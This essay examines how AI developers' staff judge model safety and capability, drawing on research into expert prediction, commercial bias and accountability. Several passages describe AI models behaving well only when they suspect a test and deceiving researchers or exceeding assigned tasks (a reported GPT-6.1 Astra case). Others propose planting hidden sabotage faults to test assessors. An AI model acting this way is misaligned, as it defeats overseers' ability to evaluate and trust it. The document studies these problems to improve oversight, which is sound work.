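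Shanteau found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they did some parts of their jobs well and others badly. For example, an auditor who is good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal.

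Model assessment seems closer to personnel selection than to grain inspection. A grain inspector judges something that does not change during the inspection, while a personnel selector has to predict how a person will behave later, in another place and with other colleagues. Heron's weights stay fixed during testing, but its behaviour depends on who uses it, for what, and with which tools, some of which nobody has built yet. Anthropic was more or less asking its staff to make a hiring decision when it asked them whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher.

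### Experts against formulas

Experts have done worse than simple formulas at hiring, which is a bad sign for model assessment. The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) says that the rules did at least as well as the clinicians in every case. The earliest comparison, from 1928, concerned 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The rule counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in a prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists did slightly better than the rule at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail.

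By 1996 there were 136 such studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the clinicians in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and their experience made little or no difference to their accuracy.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) found that, in hiring, formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for the overall judgments of experts who knew the jobs and the organisations. Squaring these correlations shows that the formulas accounted for about 19% of the variation in performance and the experts for about 8%. The gap was smaller for predicting promotions, and it almost disappeared for some measures of academic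 success.

Much of the older evidence is weak. An umbrella review of crime prediction, *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and that 89% had serious methodological limitations. But better research still supports the main result. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) combined 31 studies that directly compared structured tools with unstructured judgment, covering 45,673 judgments. The tools predicted offending better, even when the analysis accounted for the risk of bias.

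The tools are still far from accurate. Only 41% of the people they classed as high-risk for violence went on to commit a violent offence, according to Palo Alto University's summary of this research, *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*.

Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it. People give the same facts different weights from one case to the next. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Goldberg worked out how each of 29 clinicians weighted the scales of a personality test, then applied those weights to new patients. The resulting formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because each formula used the same weights every time.

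A formula can help even when its inputs are impressions. In a 1941 study that Grove and Meehl recount, a researcher predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy using a scale of 30 items, many of them vague judgments by psychiatric staff. The researcher chose the weights by judgment too. Across 343 patients, the scale predicted the correct outcome, out of five possibilities, about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for the psychiatrists' overall predictions. A gap that large in a single old study deserves some suspicion, but an AI developer could use a similar design. Heron's testers could all rate the model on the same dozen points, and the company could combine the ratings by a rule fixed beforehand. The decision would still draw on the testers' hands-on experience but would depend less on how one officer weighed it.

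These studies all concern predictions about people, so it is uncertain how far their findings carry over to AI. A fitted formula also needs many similar cases with known outcomes. Developers have such cases for coding and could collect them for tone, but they have none for catastrophes.

### Kind and wicked environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. A New York doctor in the early twentieth century was known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted the disease, and his predictions always came true because his unwashed hands spread it from patient to patient. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used this story to introduce "wicked" learning environments, where feedback is missing or misleading, as opposed to "kind" ones, where it is plentiful and accurate.

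Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, call an environment kind if the setting in which people learn matches the one in which they use what they have learned, apart from random error, and wicked if it doesn't. Their main example is a manager who uses a test to hire people. The manager never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. If the manager gives the successful ones excellent mentors, their good results may come from the mentoring, though the manager will credit the test. The sort of person who applies may also change without the manager noticing, and the test may then stop working.

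AI developers have similar problems. Anthropic and OpenAI have put strong safeguards on models that might help someone make a biological weapon. If nobody misuses such a model, staff cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was harmless all along, so they don't learn whose judgment was right. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a researcher may have just learned where one model tends to go wrong when the next arrives with different faults.

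### The same assessor, different questions

Tone is one of the easier things to learn to judge. A tester can read fifty of Heron's replies in an afternoon and see directly whether they flatter the user, and once the model is released, users complain within days. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt off had a fair chance to learn this skill, but they would have had much less chance to learn how months of mild flattery affect a vulnerable person.

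Coding also gives quick feedback, since a program usually runs or fails within minutes. This advantage shrinks as models take on longer jobs. Engineers already struggled to keep up with checking Claude Mythos Preview's work, so they may have learned of some errors late or not at all. People also learn little from feedback on the code about how much time the model saves. The developers in METR's 2025 trial could see whether their programs worked but still misjudged how AI affected their speed.

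Whether a model can replace a researcher is even harder to judge, because the answer takes months to emerge and people may still disagree about it. Anthropic created some feedback when it followed up on its employees' claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions. Employees who heard the findings could have learned to discount their initial enthusiasm, but not to notice contributions they had underrated, because the company checked only the impressive claims.

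These differences matter because a company tends to put all its questions to the same people. A researcher who is excellent at judging Heron's code may feel just as sure about whether Heron could help cause a disaster, and colleagues may trust that opinion because the researcher judges code well. A good reputation is not much of a safeguard either. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, treat superior, reproducible performance as part of what expertise means, though some researchers identify experts by asking their peers. For judgments of catastrophic risk, a developer can identify experts only by their peers' opinion.

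### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

A developer might answer that its staff have a good record, because they have approved twenty models and none has caused a catastrophe. If each release carries the same independent probability *p* of a catastrophe, that record is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk as high as about 14% per release. The chance that *n* releases in a row go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting (1 − *p*)^20 equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.139.

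The actual risk may be far below 14%, but the record alone cannot rule out a risk that almost everyone would find intolerable. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 releases without a catastrophe, or about fifty years at six releases a year.

The record also does little to show which of two assessors to believe. If one puts the risk at 0.1% per release and the other at 5%, the first would give twenty good outcomes a 98% chance and the second a 36% chance, so neither would be very surprised. The record favours the first assessor by a factor of only 2.7, and if the second had said 1%, the factor would be 1.2.

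Even this is generous, because the risk differs from model to model. The early models in the series were much weaker, so their harmlessness is weak evidence about Heron. The assessors have also never seen one of their models cause a catastrophe, so they cannot have learned which signs precede one. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, they have had no feedback to learn from, and nobody knows whether such cues exist.

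Some parts of the question are easier to learn about than others. A developer can run trials to see whether Heron helps novices plan dangerous laboratory work, and people who run many such trials may become good at predicting the results. Whether someone will try to use Heron for this, and succeed, depends on events outside the company. Predicting this is closer to long-term political forecasting, where Kahneman and Klein report that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. A developer would do well to ask its staff these questions separately.

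### When the model suspects a test

Recent AI models often identify a situation as a probable test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and they may behave differently when they do. Assessors may not know when this is happening, whereas a hiring manager can assume that applicants are on their best behaviour. Evaluation awareness could make model assessment wicked in Hogarth's sense, because assessors would be using their experience of how models behave in tests to predict how they behave elsewhere.

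Suppose Heron does something seriously wrong in 2% of ordinary sessions, and a careful assessor tries 200 sessions. If Heron behaves as it does in ordinary sessions, the assessor has a less than 2% chance of seeing no problem. If Heron recognises 90% of the sessions as tests and behaves well in those, only about 20 sessions are informative, and the chance rises to about 67%. The assessor does not know which 20 they are. After 200 good sessions, the assessor will probably feel confident, and more testing of the same kind will seem to confirm this.

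Evaluation awareness also weakens the case for a fixed formula. Kuncel and colleagues argued that a formula keeps working reasonably well when circumstances change unless a factor turns from a good sign into a bad one, which they said nobody had ever reported in hiring. Such a reversal could easily happen with AI. Perfect behaviour under pointed questioning used to be reassuring, but in a model that recognises such questions it might be a sign that the model is hiding something.

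One of the better arguments for judgment based on daily use is that a researcher who gives Heron a real bug to fix isn't staging a test, so there are fewer signs of one for the model to detect. The model could still be wrong about its situation, or behave differently inside the company than outside it. But if a developer wants its staff's impressions to add something the formal tests lack, it should probably give more weight to people who used the model for their own work than to people who were trying to expose its faults.

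### Could small failures teach assessors about large ones?

Defenders of expert judgment can reasonably reply that assessors see small failures every day, even though they have never seen a catastrophe. Models invent facts, exceed their instructions and report success on work they have not finished. If a dangerous model would show milder forms of the same faults, people who have seen thousands of them might notice that something was wrong without having seen the extreme case. Kahneman and Klein themselves regard the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a mark of real expertise, and mention doctors who realise that a patient fits no familiar category and start looking for another explanation.

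Some nurses who cared for newborn babies could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not describe how. Researchers asked them what they had noticed in particular cases and compiled a list of cues. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to train newcomers. The nurses' judgment was tacit, but it rested on signs that others could write down, check and learn. A developer could interview its best assessors in the same way, with the transcripts they assessed in front of them.

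The nurses, however, had seen many infected babies and soon learned from laboratory results which babies were infected. Model assessors get that kind of confirmation only for small failures, which may have different causes from large ones. If a model misbehaves only when the stakes are high, they would have no examples to learn from. An assessor may therefore become very good at noticing odd behaviour without learning which oddities are dangerous. Small failures can also make people complacent, as foam strikes did at NASA.

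A developer could test whether the skill transfers by planting faults. Engineers would train 20 versions of a model to have a serious hidden fault, such as sabotaging certain kinds of code, and 20 similar versions without one. Assessors would use each version for a day or two, without knowing which was which, and judge whether it was faulty. Someone who guessed would get 26 or more of the 40 right only about 4% of the time. The result would be evidence about unfamiliar dangers only if the assessors had never met those kinds of fault before. Some of the faulty versions should also behave well whenever they detect a test.

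The comparison groups matter as much as the score. If newcomers did as well as people with three years of experience, the faults were probably easy to spot. If a simple checklist did as well, the company could use the checklist, which outsiders can inspect. Experienced assessors would have shown tacit skill if they beat both, and did so again with a new set of faults.

Such trials would also train the assessors. Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments. In earlier experiments by two of them, people watched simulated outcomes of random processes and then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. If assessors learned after each trial which versions were faulty, they would get feedback on serious faults that ordinary work almost never provides. But they might learn to recognise only the faults that engineers know how to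 plant, which may look different from faults that arise by accident in training.

Developers could use real incidents to test whether skill at predicting minor faults carries over to more serious ones. Before each release, they could ask assessors to write down which moderately serious problems they expected and how likely each was, then score the predictions later. Moderately serious problems, such as a model deleting a customer's data, happen often enough for a company to learn from them within a year or two. If the assessors who were best at predicting minor faults were also best at predicting these, it would be reasonable to give more weight to their warnings about still worse outcomes. If the two skills were unrelated, there would be little reason to expect that assessors had learned anything about catastrophes from small failures.

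## Evidence that commercial interest biases expert judgment

Testing Heron's assessors with planted faults would show whether they can recognise a dangerous model when nothing depends on their answer. In a real assessment, they work for the company that wants to sell Heron, and some may own shares in it. Skilled and honest people in that position can still be biased towards the verdict that suits their employer. Researchers have measured this tendency among students, accountants and forensic experts, though apparently not yet among people who assess AI models.

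### Believing what one can justify

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it favours the conclusion one wants, often without noticing. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Ziva Kunda (1990) argued that people who do this still try to be rational. They accept the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, but their wishes affect how they search for one. For example, students who hope to do well may remember more of their successes than their failures, and may form a theory about why their personality suits academic work. They feel objective because they don't realise that they also know things that support the opposite conclusion.

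Strong evidence can force people to accept a conclusion they dislike, so motivated reasoning can bias judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. If Heron completed 2% of the research tasks, it would be hard to argue that it was ready to replace a researcher. If it completed 60%, an assessor who hopes for a release could point out that the tasks were tidier than real research and that Heron lost track of long jobs. A colleague who hopes for a delay could reply that the testers gave Heron poor tools and that it scored 15 points higher than the previous model. Both arguments are reasonable, so neither person has much reason to suspect a bias.

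On Kunda's account, bias is hard to detect by auditing a developer's records, because a biased assessor will usually have a plausible written argument. Without one, the assessor would not have reached the verdict.

### Two sides of the same lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues studied the bias with a real case from Texas, in which a motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages of testimony, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Each student privately guessed the judge's award, which was $30,560, and then the pair had half an hour to agree on a settlement while legal fees mounted. According to a review of experimental law and economics on FindLaw, plaintiffs in the 1993 study guessed $14,527 more than defendants on average, although both sides knew they had identical information.

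In a 1995 experiment described in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), some students learned their roles before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. The researchers expected that people would find it easier to read a file in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate later. Pairs who learned their roles afterwards settled 94% of the time, compared with 72% of pairs who knew from the start.

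The true effect may be smaller than the original experiment found. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but the difference was much smaller. They considered the replication successful, even though one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect.

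The bias also appears among people who argue for somebody else. *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise on an insider trading case, in which 391 law students at two leading American schools were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as the judge. In an anonymous survey afterwards, more than half of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. Most of the students had spent no more than about 40 minutes on the case, whereas Heron's assessors may have spent years at the company before they see the model.

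Interest can also influence which comparisons seem fair. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides disagreed about which other school districts were comparable with their own, each in ways that suited its interests. They may have answered strategically, since the survey was not an experiment. AI developers make similar choices when they decide which benchmarks to include in a trend or which human researcher to compare a model with.

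### Auditors who imagine a different client

Conflicts of interest may bias professionals as well as students. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American firms five problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for a potential investor in it. Auditors assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those assigned to the investor approved them 21% of the time.

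This difference is modest, and a similar one in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant. But the test was much milder than a real conflict of interest, because the clients were imaginary and nobody's fee depended on the answer. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

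Moore and colleagues then tested whether money or affiliation caused the bias. They recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, to bargain in groups of four over the sale of a company, with one agent advising the buyer and another the seller. Each agent also gave the experimenter a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million valuation made by a panel of professors. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. It made no significant difference whether the agents received a fixed fee, a share of the result or the prospect of more work from their client.

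The experiment divided 56 agents among three pay schemes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. The sums were also only a few dollars, whereas an AI researcher's shares may be worth a fortune. The safer conclusion is that people can be biased without any financial stake, so a developer would not solve the problem by giving the assessment to employees who own no shares.

The agents were partly aware of their bias. In a third experiment, in which every agent received a fixed fee, sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuations by about $1.1 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered them by about $0.6 million. Their valuations actually differed from the professors' figure by $2.4 million and $2.6 million, respectively. When the researchers let the agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of that figure, 57% did, but only 25% were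 that close.

### Forensic experts and the same four files

In real trials, lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that this makes it impossible to tell from court cases whether being hired changes an expert's opinion. Similarly, people who think an AI company's models are dangerous may refuse to work there, so if its staff disagree with outside critics, that does not show that working there changed the staff's views.

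For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders on two widely used risk scales. They deceived the experts, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defence. All the experts scored the same four files, which came from real past cases, according to Big Think.

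Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average expert on the prosecution side scored the offender higher than about 80% of those on the defence side. Other differences were smaller, and only some of the experts showed the effect. But it occurred among practising professionals using scales with fixed items. If a developer had its testers rate Heron on the same dozen points, their judgments would be more consistent but could still lean towards release.

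Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still saw bias as other people's problem. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing. A sincere assurance of independence is therefore weak evidence, even from an assessor with a long record of honesty.

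### Warnings, disclosure and listing weaknesses

A simple warning does not seem to help. Spamann reminded half the students in two classes that they had been advocates and should now answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but their predictions were no less biased. Babcock and Loewenstein had earlier told bargainers about the bias directly, and the bargainers expected the other side to show it but seemed to think they were immune. Bonuses for accuracy did not remove the bias in any of the bargaining experiments or in the sale of the company.

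There is less evidence about disclosure. Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore criticised American accounting reforms that required auditors to disclose conflicts of interest to investors. According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, two of their reasons were that investors cannot work out how much to discount an auditor's opinion, and that auditors might become more biased after disclosing a conflict. Readers of an AI system card face the same difficulty as investors. They know that the developer wrote it, but not whether to adjust its conclusion slightly or ignore it.

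In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reduced bias by asking some of the bargainers in the motorcycle case to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before they negotiated. One of the 23 pairs who made lists failed to settle, compared with nine of the 26 pairs who didn't. The two sides' guesses about the judge's award differed by about $4,700 in the pairs who made lists and about $21,800 in the others.

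The instructions also told plaintiffs that judges often award less than they expect, and told defendants the opposite. Some participants may have just followed these cues, though the earlier failure of warnings makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The experiment was small, and Babcock and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have been responding to what they thought the researchers wanted. It would still take little effort for Heron's developer to have each assessor write down the best reasons for thinking that Heron has reached the threshold before giving a verdict. The 1995 experiment suggests another easy precaution: having some assessors read anonymised transcripts and record a view before they learn which model produced them.

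### Release pressure at AI companies

OpenAI's recent release schedule gives some idea of the commercial pressure. It launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) described this pace as "breakneck speed". When a model is due about a month after the previous one, testers have little time to get to know it unless they start before the previous one is released. But a fast schedule doesn't show that pressure changed anyone's verdict, since a company can also speed up by hiring more testers or automating more of the work.

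A threshold is more suspicious if it changes as models approach it. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic narrowed the wording of its threshold for novel biological weapons, explaining that it had never intended the literal reading, which already covered many models. This is plausible, because a threshold that so many models have crossed does little to identify which ones need stronger safeguards. But people who wanted to release a model would also find the narrower reading more natural, and would explain it just as sincerely. Anthropic's decision to question only the employees whose survey answers implied higher risk is also plausible, but people who wanted a release would find that decision natural too.

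Outsiders could learn more from the direction of many such changes than from the explanation of any one. If a developer's corrections nearly always make its models easier to release, bias is a likely cause. Anthropic made at least one decision in the opposite direction when it announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. It announced this only after METR published an estimate that made it hard to argue that the threshold had not been met.

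The clearest case of a company acting against its immediate commercial interest is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Gangwar writes that during internal testing the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave up a product that people expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

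This is good evidence against the cynical view that OpenAI will release anything. It is weaker evidence about close calls, because the test results were apparently so bad that release would have been hard to justify. The company's interests were also mixed. Customers who let an AI agent use their apps do not want one that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI had already been embarrassed by having to withdraw a GPT-4o update. It could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. A better test would be a decision about a model with ambiguous results and no substitute from the same company, but outsiders seldom hear about such decisions.

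### Pride and other interests

Commercial interest can make a model look more dangerous as well as safer. Employees who have spent a year building a model may overrate its abilities and so judge it closer to a capability threshold than it is. Some Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions that turned out to be smaller than they had thought. A company may also benefit if the public believes its model is powerful enough to be dangerous. Safety researchers have a professional interest in finding threats, since doing so makes their work seem more important.

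The net effect is hard to predict and may depend on the question. An employee asked how much Heron speeds up research is describing a product they can be proud of. When the same employee is asked whether Heron has reached the threshold for automated research, a "yes" could delay the release. Commercial interest would then raise the first estimate and make a "yes" to the second question less likely, though both questions concern much the same ability. Anthropic's surveys show a similar pattern. Respondents reported large productivity gains, but very few thought the model could replace a junior colleague. Both answers may also be correct, because a tool can save a lot of time without being able to do the whole job.

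### An experiment with anonymous transcripts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures this bias among AI evaluators, but researchers could adapt the forensic study quite directly. They would give professional evaluators the same 30 anonymised transcripts of a model at work and randomly assign each evaluator to one of three groups. They would tell the first group that a developer had hired them to assess a model it hoped to release in six weeks, tell the second that a government institute had commissioned an independent check, and tell the third nothing about the client. Everyone would then estimate the probability that the model had reached a stated threshold.

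The researchers could detect bias without knowing the right answer. As Spamann points out, if group assignment is random, a systematic difference between the groups' predictions shows that at least one group is biased. This is valuable in AI safety, where the truth may not emerge for years. To learn which group was closer to the truth, the researchers could include transcripts from models with planted faults.

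They should also mix clear cases with ambiguous ones. If Kunda is right, the groups will agree about models that plainly fail or succeed and differ over the ambiguous ones. A difference of the same size across all cases would suggest another cause, such as evaluators using the rating scale differently for different clients.

A study needs more evaluators to detect a smaller effect. Researchers would need about 22 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the biggest one in the forensic study. The auditors' approval rates differed by only about 0.37 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of that size with the same probability would take about 115 people per group. Few organisations employ that many evaluators, so several organisations would have to take part.

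Evaluators usually choose what to ask the model, and transcripts would miss bias in that choice. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which volunteers played detectives and questioned suspects about a mock theft. Some had heard that 80% of suspects were guilty, others that only 20% were. These expectations substantially affected whom they believed guilty after the interview. The volunteers also reported pressing harder when the suspect was innocent. An evaluator who expects Heron to be safe might likewise ask easier questions and stop sooner. The researchers could therefore let a second set of evaluators test the model, then have people who know nothing about the supposed client compare how hard each evaluator pushed.

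Developers' employees would be the most relevant participants but also the hardest to deceive, since they might recognise their company's model from its style and would know if a release was coming. The researchers could use an unfamiliar model and tell some employees that it was an early version of their company's next product, and others that it came from a competitor. Employees could consent in advance to studies that sometimes include false information, and the researchers would tell them the truth afterwards.

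## Experiments on what having to justify a judgment does to it

If Heron's assessors have to write down the reasons for their verdicts, outsiders can check those reasons. But having to write them down may also change the verdicts. An assessor might abandon a sound hunch because it is hard to explain, or might think harder and catch a mistake. Psychologists have found both effects, and which one occurs depends largely on when people have to explain themselves and to whom.

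### Jams, courses and posters

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) provides some of the best-known evidence that explaining a judgment can harm it. The study compared 49 college students' ratings of several strawberry jams with those of trained tasters. Some of the students first analysed why they felt as they did about each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

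In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups agreed with expert opinion less than students who had simply chosen. Wilson and Schooler thought the two groups had gone wrong in different ways. People who search for reasons may settle on ones that are easy to put into words, and then base their choice on those. People who rate many attributes find something good and something bad about every option, so the options start to look alike.

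One could object that students can't be wrong about which jam they like, whatever the experts think. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) conceded that a change of attitude isn't harmful in itself and that the new attitude might even be better informed. They let students choose a poster to take home. A few weeks later, students who had explained their preferences before choosing were less satisfied with their choice than those who had not. This is better evidence of harm because the students were judging by their own standards.

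An engineer who senses that Heron is unreliable might make the same mistake as the jam tasters, writing about its slow replies because they are easy to describe and then rating it on speed. But the trained tasters had also analysed the jams, scoring them on characteristics such as sweetness, so analysis does not spoil everybody's judgment. It may do less harm to people who have learned a vocabulary for what they notice. Model assessors have such a vocabulary for software bugs, but hardly any for the ways a model can seem odd.

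The course study is also relevant to the idea of having Heron's testers rate it on a dozen points. Those ratings are still reasonable if a fixed rule combines them. If the company also wants each tester's overall impression, it should probably ask for that before the ratings.

### Describing a face

Describing a face can make people worse at recognising it. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported this effect, called verbal overshadowing, in 1990. They showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them write a description of the robber. Those who did were about 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a set of photographs.

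The original experiments were small, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues organised a much larger test with Schooler's help (*Registered replication report*, 2014). In 31 laboratories, participants watched the original 44-second video. Half then described the robber for five minutes, while the other half listed countries and their capitals. Everyone did a crossword for 20 minutes before looking at the photographs. The describers were 4 percentage points less likely to identify the robber (95% confidence interval 1 to 7).

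One of the laboratories then noticed that the organisers had put the tasks in the wrong order. In the experiment they meant to copy, the crossword came before the description. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the test in that order, the loss was 16 points (12 to 20), and every laboratory found a loss. Comparing the two orders gives good evidence that timing matters.

It is less clear which part of the timing matters. In the second version, people waited longer before describing the robber and also went straight from the description to the photographs. Either change could have caused the larger loss. Alogna and colleagues point out that the answer would matter to the police, since witnesses rarely look at a line-up within minutes of describing a suspect.

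The describers may also have become more cautious without remembering the face any less well. When they failed to find the robber, they were more likely than the other participants to say he was absent and less likely to pick the wrong man. Saying he was absent always counted as an error because he was in every set of photographs, but it would have been correct for any set that left him out.

Describing and explaining do not always interfere with judgments that people make from memory. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) asked 144 people to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. A complicated formula determined the answer, so people did better if they remembered similar bugs than if they tried to work out a rule. In 20 of the 250 training rounds,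 one group had to explain an estimate well enough for somebody else to reproduce it. Explaining neither pushed people towards rules nor made them less accurate, although the researchers had expected it to do both.

They then tried a simpler formula with 110 people, expecting explanation to help, but accuracy again did not improve. The people who explained themselves were only slightly less confident immediately afterwards. The results may differ from the jam study's because these participants learned the right answer after every training round, while the jam tasters never did.

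### Who is asking, and when

In the jam and face experiments, people explained themselves without having to persuade anyone, whereas Heron's assessors would be writing for a reader who might disagree. Psychologists use the term "accountability" for the expectation that one may have to justify one's views to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the already large literature on it and concluded that accountability is most likely to make people think hard and critically if they learn about it before they form an opinion and do not know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how people reached a judgment than in what they concluded.

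These conditions are hard to meet. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who did much of this research, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, show what happens when the conditions are not met. They asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty and university tuition fees. Some expected their answers to be completely anonymous. The rest expected to justify their views to another participant. The researchers described that participant as liberal to some, as conservative to others, and gave the rest no description. Half of all the participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and half did so afterwards.

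Trained coders scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and someone who recognised two sides without connecting them scored 3. The average scores were:

| Audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
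| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability clearly made people's thinking more complex only when they did not know the audience's views and had not yet taken a position. Once they had taken a position, it made their thinking simpler, because they concentrated on reasons they were right.

People who knew the audience's views and wrote down their thoughts before stating a position tended to shift towards those views. On a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers were more liberal, their average position was 5.49 for a liberal audience and 4.37 for a conservative one, compared with 4.80 for people who expected to stay anonymous. People who stated a position straight away hardly shifted, so the others had apparently reasoned their way towards the audience's view. Tetlock and colleagues had expected a quick, almost automatic adjustment instead. If Heron's assessors did the same, an auditor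 could not tell from the file that they would have argued differently for another reader.

The experiment measured how people thought, not whether they were right, because nobody can mark an opinion on the death penalty as correct. Even the highest average score was about 2 out of 7. In a National Academies volume on intelligence analysis, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers also distinguish between changing what analysts say they think, which is all a written record contains, and changing what they really think.

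### Answering for the method or the result

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a judgment, and outcome accountability means having to answer for whether it was right. Researchers long preferred process accountability because they worried that people who answer only for results become anxious, think less carefully, and get no help in improving. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates, who compared the two in 1996, likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

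Hoffmann and colleagues asked participants to judge other people's attitudes. They report that holding participants accountable for their judgment process did not improve overall accuracy. It improved calibration (how closely stated probabilities matched how often participants were right) in one experiment and discrimination (how well they told true cases from false ones) in another. Accountable participants also paid more attention to irrelevant information. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that process accountability has often looked good because researchers compared it with outcome accountability, which may do harm, rather than with no accountability.

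Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so participants had little chance to learn from their results. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes one that lasted ten months. In a tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency, 1,850 volunteers estimated the probabilities of political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They all took the same 90-minute training course, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their process, or both equally.

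Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters, who were not competing with the participants and rated how useful the participants' written reasons were.

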